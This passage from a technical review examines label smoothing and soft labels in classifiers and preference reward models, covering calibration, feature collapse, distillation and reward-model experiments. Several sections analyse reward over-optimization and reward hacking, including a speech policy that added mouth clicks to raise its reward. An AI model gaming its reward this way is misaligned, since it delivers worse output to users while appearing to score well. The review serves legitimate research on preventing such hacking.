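Suppose a partly trained model predicts a 90% chance that a wins in each of two pairs, but the true probability is 0.99 in the first and 0.2 in the second. With hard labels, the average slopes of the loss with respect to the margin are −0.09 and 0.70, so training widens the first margin and quickly narrows the second. With ε = 0.1, the slopes are 0.008 and 0.64, so the model stops gaining confidence on the first pair and corrects the second about 9% more slowly. If training ended soon afterwards, the two pairs would be harder to tell apart than with hard labels.

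This effect disappears if the model fits every preference exactly, because smoothing then compresses the margins without changing their order. Smoothing can harm the ranking only where a finite network misses that exact fit, either because training stopped early or the network can't fit all the pairs at once.

Smoothing also makes such misses more likely to change the ranking of pairs. The margins for preferences of 0.9 and 0.99 are 2.40 apart with hard labels and 0.60 apart with ε = 0.1, so an error of 1 in either margin could reverse their order with smoothing but not without it. Smoothing compresses noise from the random sampling of labels by the same mapping, so it doesn't make that noise more likely to reorder pairs. Errors from other causes, such as interference between pairs that share parameters, may or may not shrink along with the margins.

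The repair doesn't carry over to preference pairs. A pair has only two scores, and after centring they are h/2 and −h/2. Dividing the larger by the p-norm gives 2^(−1/p) whatever the margin h is, so every pair would get the same confidence. Temperature scaling and other corrections that always increase with the margin can't help either, because they preserve the faulty order.

Xia and colleagues ran small tests with two classes, on two tabular datasets and on film reviews. The smoothed networks were again worse at ranking their errors, although their accuracy was similar on the tabular data and better on the reviews. The effect on the tabular data was weaker than in the image experiments, and the researchers warn that these estimates are imprecise because there were so few errors. They used α = 0.6, or ε = 0.3, which is six times the ε that corresponds to the usual α = 0.1. The tests support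 the direction of the argument for two classes but provide little evidence about mild smoothing.

Preference data also raise a different ranking question, namely whether the model is less certain where people disagree more. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested this on classifiers, using data with several human labels per item. With α = 0.2, smoothing brought predictions closer to the distribution of human labels, lowering the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, compared with 0.487 for hard labels. Smoothing did little harm by this measure but didn't help, because it gives every item an equally uncertain target.

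Softening each label by a different amount may avoid the trade-off. *Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing* (2022) smoothed each medical image's label according to the confidence of a network trained on hard labels. In the best of four variants, the ECE fell from 8.9% to 3.2%, while the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate the two classes, rose from 84.7 to 86.2. This area doesn't quite measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

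### Why ranking matters when rewards are uncertain

One defence against over-optimization is to discount a reward when the reward model is unsure of it. This can work even if the model is overconfident, as long as its more confident judgements are more often right. Suppose a developer accepts a new response over the reference policy's only if the reward model is at least 90% confident that it is better, but these judgements are right only 80% of the time. Raising the threshold solves the problem unless the mistakes are among the most confident judgements. In that case, a higher threshold removes good responses and keeps the bad ones.

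Optimization makes this worse because it favours outputs that still score well after the discount. Average calibration can look good even when the few errors with the highest scores determine what the policy learns. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, smoothing also did the most damage at the top of the confidence range.

The argument applies most directly to methods that use the reward model's own probability as a measure of uncertainty. A prediction of 0.5 can mean that people are evenly split or that the model has no information about the responses. Some methods try to detect the second case separately, for example by training several reward models and checking whether their predictions agree. Xia and colleagues found similar damage with three other scores computed from a single network's outputs, but that result doesn't show how smoothing affects disagreement between networks.

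### Measurements on reward models

No published experiment seems to have compared the calibration error of the same reward model with and without label smoothing, although *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) used expected calibration error (ECE) to evaluate reward models.

The closest evidence comes from randomly flipped labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs. Flipping 30% of the training labels lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.183 to 0.086. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B Chat still kept 93.6% of its peak accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Random flipping at this rate has the same expected loss as smoothing with ε = 0.3, so smoothing might well have a similar effect. The two still differ in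 practice, because each flipped label is a hard target that a large network can memorize.

The lower ECE also doesn't by itself show that the model's confidence became more informative. Shen and colleagues measured ECE with each pair presented in both orders, so the average label was exactly 0.5 and a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an ECE of zero. The predictions did move towards 0.5 as the share of flipped labels rose. The accuracy figure rules out a complete collapse to 0.5, but it doesn't show whether the model was still less confident on the pairs it got wrong.

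Comparisons between existing reward models are more favourable to calibration. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) computed the ECE of models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses, and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, where one small error can make a response wrong. But these models differ in many ways besides calibration, so the correlation can't show that lowering a model's ECE by smoothing its labels would make it better for training a policy.

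## Lost information and collapsed representations

Label smoothing also changes the internal features a network uses to compute its scores. A classifier's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers called a feature vector, which the network compares with a learned template for each class. Müller and colleagues explain that a high logit for a class roughly means the feature vector is close to that class's template. A hard target only requires the correct template to be much closer than the others. A smoothed target gives every wrong class the same probability, so the loss is lowest when the feature vector is equally far from all the wrong templates.

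Müller and colleagues showed this by projecting the features of three classes at a time onto the plane through their templates. Hard targets produced broad clusters, and smoothing with α = 0.1 tightened them, often at the corners of a regular triangle. One ImageNet example used two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. With hard targets, the images varied continuously between the poodles and the fish, so the features reflected how much each poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing nearly erased that variation. The networks could still be about equally accurate, at 86.8% and 86.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

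To measure the lost information, the researchers took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the CIFAR-10 training images and computed the difference between each image's airplane and dog logits. They then estimated the mutual information between the image and this difference, which measures how much the difference reveals about which image produced it. Random crops and reflections of each image supplied the noise. The maximum for 600 images is log 600, or 6.4 nats. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing, to slightly above log 2 (0.69 nats), the amount of information in the airplane-or-dog label alone.

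A reduction in scale alone can't explain the decline, because halving every logit would halve both the differences between images and the noise from cropping, leaving the mutual information unchanged. The result is relevant to preference tuning because the margin of a preference pair is also a difference between two scores.

### Smoothed networks as teachers

If a student network learns from the similarities between classes reflected in its teacher's scores, a teacher that has lost this information should be less useful. Müller and colleagues first noticed this with handwritten digits. A teacher trained with hard targets and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout was better, at 0.59%, but its student was worse, at 0.91%. Because the teachers differed in both smoothing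 and dropout, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

In their cleaner CIFAR-10 experiment, they distilled a 56-layer network into AlexNet, a smaller and older design. When the teachers were trained on hard targets and their scores were softened by temperature, the students all beat students trained directly with label smoothing. When the teachers were trained with label smoothing, the students did no better than the directly trained ones and sometimes worse, although smoothing had made the teachers more accurate.

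Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. They agree that smoothing erases information, but argue that the tight clusters also move similar classes further apart. A student can easily tell a poodle from a fish, so the lost information matters little there, and the extra separation helps with the harder task of telling two breeds of poodle apart. On ImageNet, smoothing a ResNet-50 teacher raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 71.4% to 71.8% and that of a ResNet-50 student from 76.3% to 77.1%. On a set of bird photographs, the gains were 1.3 and 1.4 points. However, the smoothed teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate on the birds, which may explain those gains.

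Shen and colleagues also measured how much the predicted probabilities varied within each class. Label smoothing reduced this variance only from 0.322 to 0.311 in ResNet-50 and hardly at all in ResNet-18. But the variance depends mainly on the largest probabilities, whereas distillation relies on the small ones given to wrong classes, so this measure could miss much of the information that smoothing erases.

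Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, attribute the disagreement to the distillation temperature T. The table lists their results for students of hard-target teachers first, then for students of smoothed teachers (α = 0.1). Scores are accuracy (%), except for translation, which is scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

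| Task and student | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5 / 71.6 | 71.3 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 66.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 76.1 | 75.4 / 75.8 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 80.2 / 80.9 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 78.2 |
| English–German translation | 24.9 / 25.1 | 23.1 / 23.4 | 22.0 / 22.1 |

A higher temperature raises the teacher's probabilities for the most similar wrong classes, while those for unrelated classes stay close to zero. According to Chandrasegaran and colleagues, the student's features for one breed of poodle then drift towards those of the other breed, which undoes the extra separation that smoothing created. They recommend using smoothed teachers only at T = 1.

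Temperature explains only part of the disagreement. The smoothed teacher did clearly worse at T = 3 with the small image student, but not with the larger one or in translation. Müller and colleagues used T = 1 for all their smoothed CIFAR-10 teachers, a temperature at which this account predicts no harm. Their result on handwritten digits fits the account better, because the student matched the teacher's logits directly, which has the same effect as a high temperature.

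Smoothing removes information, but later evidence mostly favours smoothed teachers, so the loss doesn't reliably hurt students. *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) compared smoothed teachers with hard-target teachers in seven teacher-student pairings, and the smoothed teachers did better in six. The paper's own method fixes the probability of the labelled class but learns how to divide the remainder among the wrong classes, so a car's label can give more to "truck" than to "frog". Teachers trained this way did best in all seven pairings, beating ordinary smoothing by 0.9 points in one and by at most 0.6 in the others. Shen and colleagues also cite a finding by Lukasik and others that smoothed teachers help when the training labels are noisy, as preference labels usually are.

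### The part of the loss that strengthens errors

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, trace some of the damage to what smoothing does when the network is wrong. For K classes, smoothing adds the following term to the hard-target loss:

α(z(c) − z̄) = (α/K) Σ (z(c) − z(j))

Here z(c) is the logit of the labelled class, z̄ is the average logit, and the sum runs over the other classes j. A class with a logit below z(c) contributes a positive amount, so training narrows the gap and restrains confidence. A class with a logit above z(c), which the network wrongly prefers, contributes a negative amount, and training can make that amount more negative by widening the gap.

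Suppose the labelled class has a logit of 2 and two wrong classes have logits of 5 and 0. With α = 0.1, the smoothing term adds 0.067 to the loss for the class at 0 and subtracts 0.1 for the class at 5. Raising the logit of 5 to 6 would lower the smoothing term by a further 0.033. The rest of the loss still pushes towards the labelled class, so smoothing slows the correction but doesn't reverse it.

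Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts separately in a vision transformer on ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.2% with hard targets, 75.9% with ordinary smoothing, 76.0% with the restraining part alone, and 73.6% with the error-strengthening part alone. The last result overstates the harm, because the researchers divided the error-strengthening part by the number of classes ranked above the labelled one instead of by K = 1,000. When the network ranked only one wrong class above the labelled one, that part was 1,000 times as strong as in ordinary smoothing. Removing the error-strengthening part from ordinary smoothing improved accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

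Their replacement, MaxSup, penalizes the highest logit, whether or not it belongs to the labelled class:

α(z(max) − z̄)

MaxSup is equivalent to label smoothing when the network predicts the correct class. When the network is wrong, the penalty lowers the score of the wrongly predicted class instead of the labelled one. A ResNet-50 reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet with hard targets, 76.9% with label smoothing and 77.7% with MaxSup.

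The researchers also measured how much this network's features varied among images of the same class. To test how useful the features were for another task, they kept them fixed and trained a linear classifier on them for CIFAR-10. The table includes the logit penalty, an older method that shrinks all logits.

| Training method | Variation, training images | Variation, held-out images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
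|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.311 | 0.331 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.263 | 0.254 | 74.6% |
| Logit penalty | 0.284 | 0.314 | 72.4% |
| MaxSup | 0.293 | 0.300 | 81.0% |

Smoothing reduced the variation by 15% on training images and 23% on held-out ones, and MaxSup avoided about 60% of that reduction. But more variation doesn't always mean more useful features. The logit penalty preserved more variation than MaxSup on held-out images but had the lowest accuracy on the new task.

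The transfer result also depends on how the linear classifier is fitted. When the researchers tried a wider range of settings for it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 91.7% for hard targets, 90.1% for smoothing and 91.0% for MaxSup. Much of the information that had seemed lost was therefore still in the features, but harder to extract. Smoothing still did worse than hard targets on all six datasets in this second test, by as much as 6.1 points. MaxSup did better than smoothing on all six and worse than hard targets on five.

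Features can also collapse without smoothing. If training continues long after a classifier fits its data, the features of each class tend to converge on a single point, and these points end up equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers for 800 epochs and found that smoothing with α = 0.05 made the collapse faster and more complete. After temperature scaling, the smoothed networks were worse calibrated on all three datasets, with expected calibration errors of 1.9%, 6.5% and 2.1%, against 1.4%, 5.6% and 1.3% for hard targets. The researchers attribute this to misclassified images ending up close to the centre of the wrong class, where the network is most confident. That would connect the collapse to the confident mistakes that Xia and colleagues found in smoothed classifiers.

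### What two options leave to lose

A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so there are no resemblances among wrong answers to erase and no scores to equalize. For the same reason, the method of Chhabra and colleagues has nothing to divide and reduces to ordinary smoothing. The classes are also equally spaced automatically, since two points are always opposite each other about their midpoint. Smoothing could still lose information about how decisively the preferred response wins.

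Two-class networks can still develop simpler internal representations. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) replaced the label with a random one in 20% of training steps, which has the same expected loss as label smoothing with ε = 0.1. In a small network with 240 hidden neurons, the number active on a typical input fell from about 94 to 47, and the test error fell from 49% to 21%. This was an artificial task, and fewer active neurons don't necessarily mean tighter clusters, but the result suggests that losing internal variety isn't always harmful.

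A single hard label doesn't record how decisive a preference is. A reward model has to infer that from similar pairs, and differences in how fast it learns each pair can preserve some of this information. Suppose one pair's margin grows four times as fast as another's because many similar pairs support it. If gradient descent acts directly on the margins, hard labels might take the slower one to 2.90 and the faster one to 4.34. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and the same amount of training, the margins would be 2.00 and 2.20. Both are close to the smoothed target of 2.20, so the gap between them is 0.20 instead of 1.44.

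Comparisons among three or more responses prevent a complete collapse. If a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, the three margins can't all equal 2.20, because the margin between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best fit gives margins of 1.63, 1.63 and 3.27. A dataset with only one pair per prompt has no such constraint, so a reward model that fits each pair separately would lose all information about which preferences were strong.

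Conflicting labels also counteract collapse. Müller and colleagues apply their explanation of erasure only to networks that fit nearly all their training examples. Their translation network predicted only about 80% of the training tokens correctly, and they were unsure which kind of teacher would be better for that task. A reward model that can't fit all its noisy labels may likewise keep more variation than an image classifier.

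### When the model disagrees with the label

For a preference pair, the term εh, derived by Wang and colleagues, produces both the restraining and error-strengthening effects by pushing the recorded winner's margin down at a constant rate. If the margin is positive, the push restrains the model's confidence in the label. If it is negative, the model ranks the pair against the label, and the push increases that disagreement. At a margin of −2, the hard-label loss has a slope of −0.88 and the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 has a slope of −0.78, so smoothing weakens the correction toward the label by about 11%.

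A weaker correction is harmful if the label is right and useful if it is wrong. Suppose a reward model judges 80% of its training pairs correctly, 10% of the labels are wrong, and these errors are independent. The model will then wrongly contradict a correct label on 18% of the pairs and rightly contradict a wrong label on 8%. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the figures become 15% and 20%. Under these assumptions, a weaker correction protects correct judgements more often than mistakes once the labels are less accurate than the model. In practice, both raters and models presumably make more mistakes on close pairs, so their mistakes won't be independent.

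Zhou and colleagues designed MaxSup for classifiers, but its formula also applies to pairs. With α = 2ε, the added term is ε|h| instead of εh. This term always pushes the margin towards zero, so a model that contradicts the label moves towards it faster, even when the label is wrong and the model was right.

MaxSup also treats close preferences badly. Suppose raters prefer a to b with probability p, and the model sees many such comparisons. With MaxSup, the average loss for a positive margin is lowest where

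σ(h) = p − ε

If p is within ε of 0.5, no positive or negative margin satisfies the corresponding condition, so the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. With ε = 0.1, a preference of 0.75 becomes 0.70 under smoothing and 0.65 under MaxSup. A preference of 0.6 becomes 0.58 under smoothing, but a tie under MaxSup. MaxSup preserves information in image classifiers, but it would erase the weaker preferences in a reward model.

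### The reward model as a teacher

A policy learns from a reward model's scores much as a student network learns from a teacher's outputs in distillation, so information missing from the scores can't reach the policy. But the policy gets a single number per response, and the reward model scores new responses rather than its own training examples. Evidence from classifiers is mixed on whether the loss is less serious on new inputs. Müller and colleagues saw one tight training cluster spread out again on held-out photographs, but Zhou and colleagues measured a larger loss of variation on held-out images than on training images.

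Losing information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another could make reward hacking easier, even if every comparison in the data keeps its correct winner. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one of equal length 99% of the time. Between two correct answers, they choose one that is 100 tokens longer 60% of the time. The margins are 4.60 for correctness and 0.41 for each 100 extra tokens. If the reward model adds these effects and extends the length preference indefinitely, a wrong answer needs about 1,130 extra tokens to outscore a correct one. Label smoothing compresses large margins most. With ε = 0.1, the margins become 2.11 and 0.32, and the wrong answer needs only about 650 extra tokens.

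This calculation assumes that the model learns the two preferences separately, and no experiment described here confirms that smoothed reward models behave this way. The studies of tight clusters, reduced variation and neural collapse all used classifiers. None of this work tests whether label smoothing collapses a reward model's features, or whether that worsens over-optimization. A direct test could adapt Müller and colleagues' measurement by replacing random crops of an image with paraphrases of a response. If smoothing causes the same loss of information, score differences between responses of unequal quality should shrink relative to those between paraphrases.

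Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that responses with similar hidden states in the policy's deep layers tend to receive similar rewards. To address over-optimization, they feed these hidden states into the reward model and keep updating a small part of it while the policy trains. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same reinforcement-learning algorithm alone. The result suggests that hidden states carry information a reward model can use, but the method uses hard labels and doesn't penalize the hidden states, so it doesn't test whether preventing collapse would help.

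Huang and colleagues ran into a related problem late in training. The policy's responses to a prompt became more alike, and the reward model often scored them almost identically, which left little to learn from. They therefore added a loss term that widens the score differences within each group of responses, whereas label smoothing would tend to narrow them. This helps only if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, because it also amplifies mistaken differences.

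## Soft labels in training reward models

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) contains the earliest known comparison of soft and hard labels in preference tuning. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies marked A and B, and a principle, such as preferring the reply a wise and ethical person would give. They rescaled the model's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" to add up to 1 and used them as the label for the pair. They then trained a reward model on about 183,000 such pairs and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it to guide the assistant's reinforcement learning.

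These soft labels gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were already fairly well calibrated. But when the labelling model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it usually settled on one reply, so the probabilities were nearly 0 or 1 and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly. A limit of 40% to 60% helped more, and the researchers used it for their main results.

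When nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, limiting labels to between 40 and 60% gives nearly every winner a label of 0.6. This is almost the same as constant smoothing with ε = 0.4, and it holds the target margin at 0.41. The paper therefore provides evidence on both labels that reflect doubt about the individual pair and strong smoothing that treats all pairs alike.

Bai and colleagues present softer labels as one of several remedies for over-training, along with rewording the principles and using 16 of them instead of one. An over-trained assistant answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers compared the labels only qualitatively. They collected more than 18,000 human judgements to compare their assistants, but they give no scores for assistants trained with different labels. Their test is more relevant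 than reward-model accuracy because they optimized a policy, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

The cause is also uncertain. All the reinforcement-learning runs used the same settings, so smaller margins may have worked like a larger β and kept the assistant closer to its starting point. The same reward model also learned helpfulness from human choices, so capping only the harmlessness labels at 60% probably shifted the balance towards helpfulness, which alone could make an overly harsh assistant milder.

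### Where a pair's own label comes from

Constant smoothing adds no information about individual pairs. Labels that carry such information usually come from the votes of several people, graded ratings or an AI judge. Some methods, such as Iterative Data Smoothing, use the reward model's own predictions.

Votes are the most direct source of soft labels, and they are often split. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. If every pair were equally contested, 73% agreement would mean that about 84% of labellers favoured the same response, and the correct margin would be about 1.6.

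Most of this disagreement seems to reflect taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, both with several annotators per pair. They read samples of the contested pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Annotators differed over how long the answer should be in 38% of the first sample and 44% of the second, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. When people disagree about a pair because of taste, the share of votes is the right label.

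However, a share based on three or four votes is a rough estimate. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that classifiers should learn from the distribution of annotators' votes because it estimates the true probabilities far better than any single vote. But *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026), which used photographs that many people had labelled, found that training on the individual votes in turn worked better than training on their average when there were only a few votes per photograph. With all the votes, the two methods did equally well. Both have the same expected loss, so the difference must arise during training. The finding hasn't been tested on reward models, but preference datasets rarely have more than a few votes per pair.

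Graded ratings are cheaper because one person can supply them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 asked annotators to choose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For training, the developers merged the top two levels and discarded pairs rated at the other two. Liu and colleagues propose turning each level into a probability instead. For example, they would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, and then use 0.75 as the label.

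How strongly people prefer an answer is different from how many people prefer it. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone will slightly prefer the one without it. A label of 0.75 might reflect that slight preference, but it would be far too low as a prediction of how people choose. The proposed instruction deals with this problem only if annotators can set aside their own reaction and estimate what others would prefer.

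AI judges raise a similar problem when they give scores instead of probabilities. One method applies the sigmoid to the difference between two scores on a ten-point scale, so a gap of one point becomes a label of 0.73 and a gap of three points becomes 0.95. The formula doesn't ensure that these labels match how often people would agree, and scoring the same answers out of five would give softer labels.

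### Graded labels and accuracy on new pairs

Liu and colleagues give a statistical reason to prefer finer labels. They assume that annotators' labels for a pair average out to the true share of people who prefer a given response, whatever scale the annotators use. Hard labels, three-level labels and exact probabilities then have the same expected loss, but the coarser labels are noisier. They prove that finer labels lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise, and so tighten the bound on the gap between training and test performance.

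To test this, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to judge about 80,000 pairs and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew coarser labels at random, keeping them correct on average, and trained two small reward models on each type of label, with five runs per setting. The table shows RewardBench accuracy (%). The variance column gives the label noise when 70% of people prefer the response.

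| Label | Variance of the label | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 or 1) | 0.21 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 0.06 | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 0.02 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 0 | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Allowing a tie brought most of the improvement, as the variances would suggest. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the exact probabilities raised accuracy by only about half a point or less. One teacher supplied every label and only the noise differed, so the design isolates the effect of noise. But the hard labels were drawn at random, so they often contradicted the teacher's preference. A developer using an AI judge would normally record the response it rates higher every time, and the experiment did not test this.

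A further experiment by Liu and colleagues gives rare evidence of overconfidence. They trained reward models on 32,768 pairs, varied the share labelled as ties, and measured the cross-entropy between the models' predictions and the teacher's probabilities. Without ties, the loss was 1.04 for the Llama model and 6.48 for the Gemma model. Both losses were higher than the 0.69 a model would get by always predicting 50%, even though both models ranked more than 90% of the held-out pairs correctly. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed for Llama and rose by 1.7 points for Gemma, but with 50% or 75% ties the Gemma model did slightly worse than with none. When every pair was a tie, both models failed completely, because giving all responses the same score fits such data perfectly.

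Real votes produced a less encouraging result. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on either the majority choice for each pair or every annotator's vote, which amounts to using the vote shares as soft labels. They then measured each model's average confidence in the response it favoured, using held-out pairs from the dataset with four annotators per pair. Training on all the votes lowered confidence from 0.79 to 0.67 where the annotators had agreed on a winner, and from 0.66 to 0.58 where most had called the pair a tie. In both cases, the corresponding reward margin shrank by roughly half, much as it would if all the rewards were divided by two.

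Training on soft labels from all the votes made the reward models less confident, but they remained about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. The vote shares recorded which training pairs were contested, so the models must have failed to generalize this to new pairs. Switching to a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each response, instead of a single number, did help. It raised the area under the ROC curve for separating contested from agreed pairs by 0.16.

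In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using an AI teacher's scores. They trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on responses to 10,000 prompts, with GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B as the teacher. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on RewardBench.

| What the student learned from | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Soft labels, from the sigmoid of the score gap | 71.6 | 72.5 |
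| The score gap itself, with a squared-error loss | 72.7 | 75.7 |

The two graded methods have the same target margin but differ in how strongly they correct deviations from it. If the gap is 4, cross-entropy pushes a margin of 2 up with a slope of 0.10 but pulls a margin of 6 down with a slope of 0.016. Squared error corrects both margins equally strongly. Its better results suggest that a soft label may set a sensible target but do too little to correct margins that overshoot it.

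Soft labels had mixed effects on the students' preference for elaborate answers, a weakness that matters for reward hacking. RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs, has a hard section in which the correct response has a plainer style than the wrong one. Students trained on hard labels got only 13.6% and 19.8% of these pairs right, which shows a strong preference for elaborate answers. Soft labels raised the figures to 22.2% and 24.6%, still far below chance. In a separate test on a dataset that already had high-quality labels, soft labels based on the teachers' scores lowered accuracy on this section from 43.2% to 36.7% and 35.2%. This may be because the teachers' scores also reward style, as GPT-4o itself gets only 48.2% of these pairs right.

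None of these studies shows that graded labels lead to a better policy. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured only the reward models' predictions. Zhou, Huang and their co-authors used their reward models for reinforcement learning, and the resulting policies scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher on a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval than policies trained with a hard-label reward model. But their full method also rewrites rejected responses and trains the reward model to keep predicting text, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the graded scores.

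### Smoothing every pair by the same amount

Constant smoothing can still help by changing how a reward model learns, even though it adds no information about any pair. To study which pairs benefit, Wang, Zheng and their co-authors trained ten reward models on the same public Anthropic dataset, with the data in different orders, and averaged the margins the models gave each recorded winner. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which suggests that their labels are wrong. GPT-4's judgements on held-out data support this reading. It agreed with the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those with averages near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

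The researchers then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Smoothing helped on the tenth with the strongest preferences, where the hard-label loss fell rapidly to zero and the researchers thought the model learned superficial patterns. It also reduced the damage from the tenth most likely to have wrong labels. On pairs with averages near zero, it had almost no effect, which fits the compression formula because the formula leaves an even preference unchanged. Constant smoothing therefore does least for ambiguous pairs, even though people often cite them as the reason for softening labels.

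These researchers also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 judge the results. For this test, they smoothed only the labels they suspected were wrong and added a term that widens the margin on strong preferences. The resulting policies were clearly less harmful and somewhat more helpful than those trained with the standard reward model. Flipping the suspect labels also worked. They did not train a policy with smoothing alone.

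The cleanest test of smoothing is in *GRAM*, by Wang, Gan and colleagues. Their reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and answers "A" or "B", and the margin h is the difference between the logits of these two answers. Since the smoothed loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus εh, it learns from pairs much like a model that scores single responses. GRAM first learns to write both responses to a prompt, without preference labels, and then learns the preferences with ε = 0.1. The researchers tested the 3-billion-parameter version on Unified-Feedback, the source of its training data, and on RewardBench. The table shows accuracy in % and also includes a version without the first stage.

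| Smoothing | GRAM: Unified-Feedback | GRAM: RewardBench | No first stage: Unified-Feedback | No first stage: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 82.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| Ordinary | 69.1 | 82.5 | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| GRAM's own form | 70.6 | 83.6 | 66.7 | 80.2 |

GRAM's smoothing gives all of ε to the other answer. Ordinary smoothing presumably spreads it over the model's whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, in which case the losing answer gets a target probability of less than one in a million. The target margin between "A" and "B" would then be about 14 instead of 2.2, which would barely soften the preference. This would explain why ordinary smoothing did so little. The gains from GRAM's form are modest, at 1.4 to 2.2 points, but they appear on both benchmarks and with both kinds of training.

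In the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy was highest at ε = 0.1 on RewardBench and at about 0.01 on Unified-Feedback. Smoothing above 0.1 reduced both. Bai and colleagues got their best results from labels equivalent to ε = 0.4. These results needn't conflict, because the value of ε that gives the most accurate rankings of existing pairs may not be the one that best restrains a policy during optimization.

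Wang, Gan and their co-authors also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The win rate was 6.8% with the unsmoothed reward model that skips the first stage, and 8.8% with the smoothed version. The length-corrected win rates were 5.8% and 7.9%. This is the only comparison in these studies that varies smoothing alone and measures the quality of an optimized policy's responses.

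A smaller reward scale can't explain the improvement here, although it might in *Constitutional AI*. The reward is the probability that a response beats a reference answer, and the researchers standardized it using the mean and variance of recent rewards. If a model fitted the smoothed labels exactly, every probability p would become ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and standardizing would undo that change. Any real gain must therefore come from how smoothing affects a network that fits the labels imperfectly.

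This is still weak evidence for soft preference labels. The smoothed model used ordinary label smoothing, which may barely soften the choice between "A" and "B". Freezing the model's embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, gave a win rate of 8.0% (7.8% after the length correction), nearly the same as the smoothed model's. The researchers also picked each policy's checkpoint by its reward on validation prompts, so the policies may have ended at different distances from the reference. The full GRAM method did better, at 12.6%, and its quality scores kept rising during training while those of the other reward models soon declined. But the full method combines smoothing with the extra training stage.

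*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used label smoothing explicitly to counter reward hacking in a system that generates emotional speech. The reward model classifies speech into five emotions, and the policy learns to produce speech that the model assigns to the requested one. With an ordinary reward model, the policy learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward but made the speech sound worse. The researchers retrained the reward model with label smoothing, mixtures of recordings, and small disturbances chosen to mislead it.

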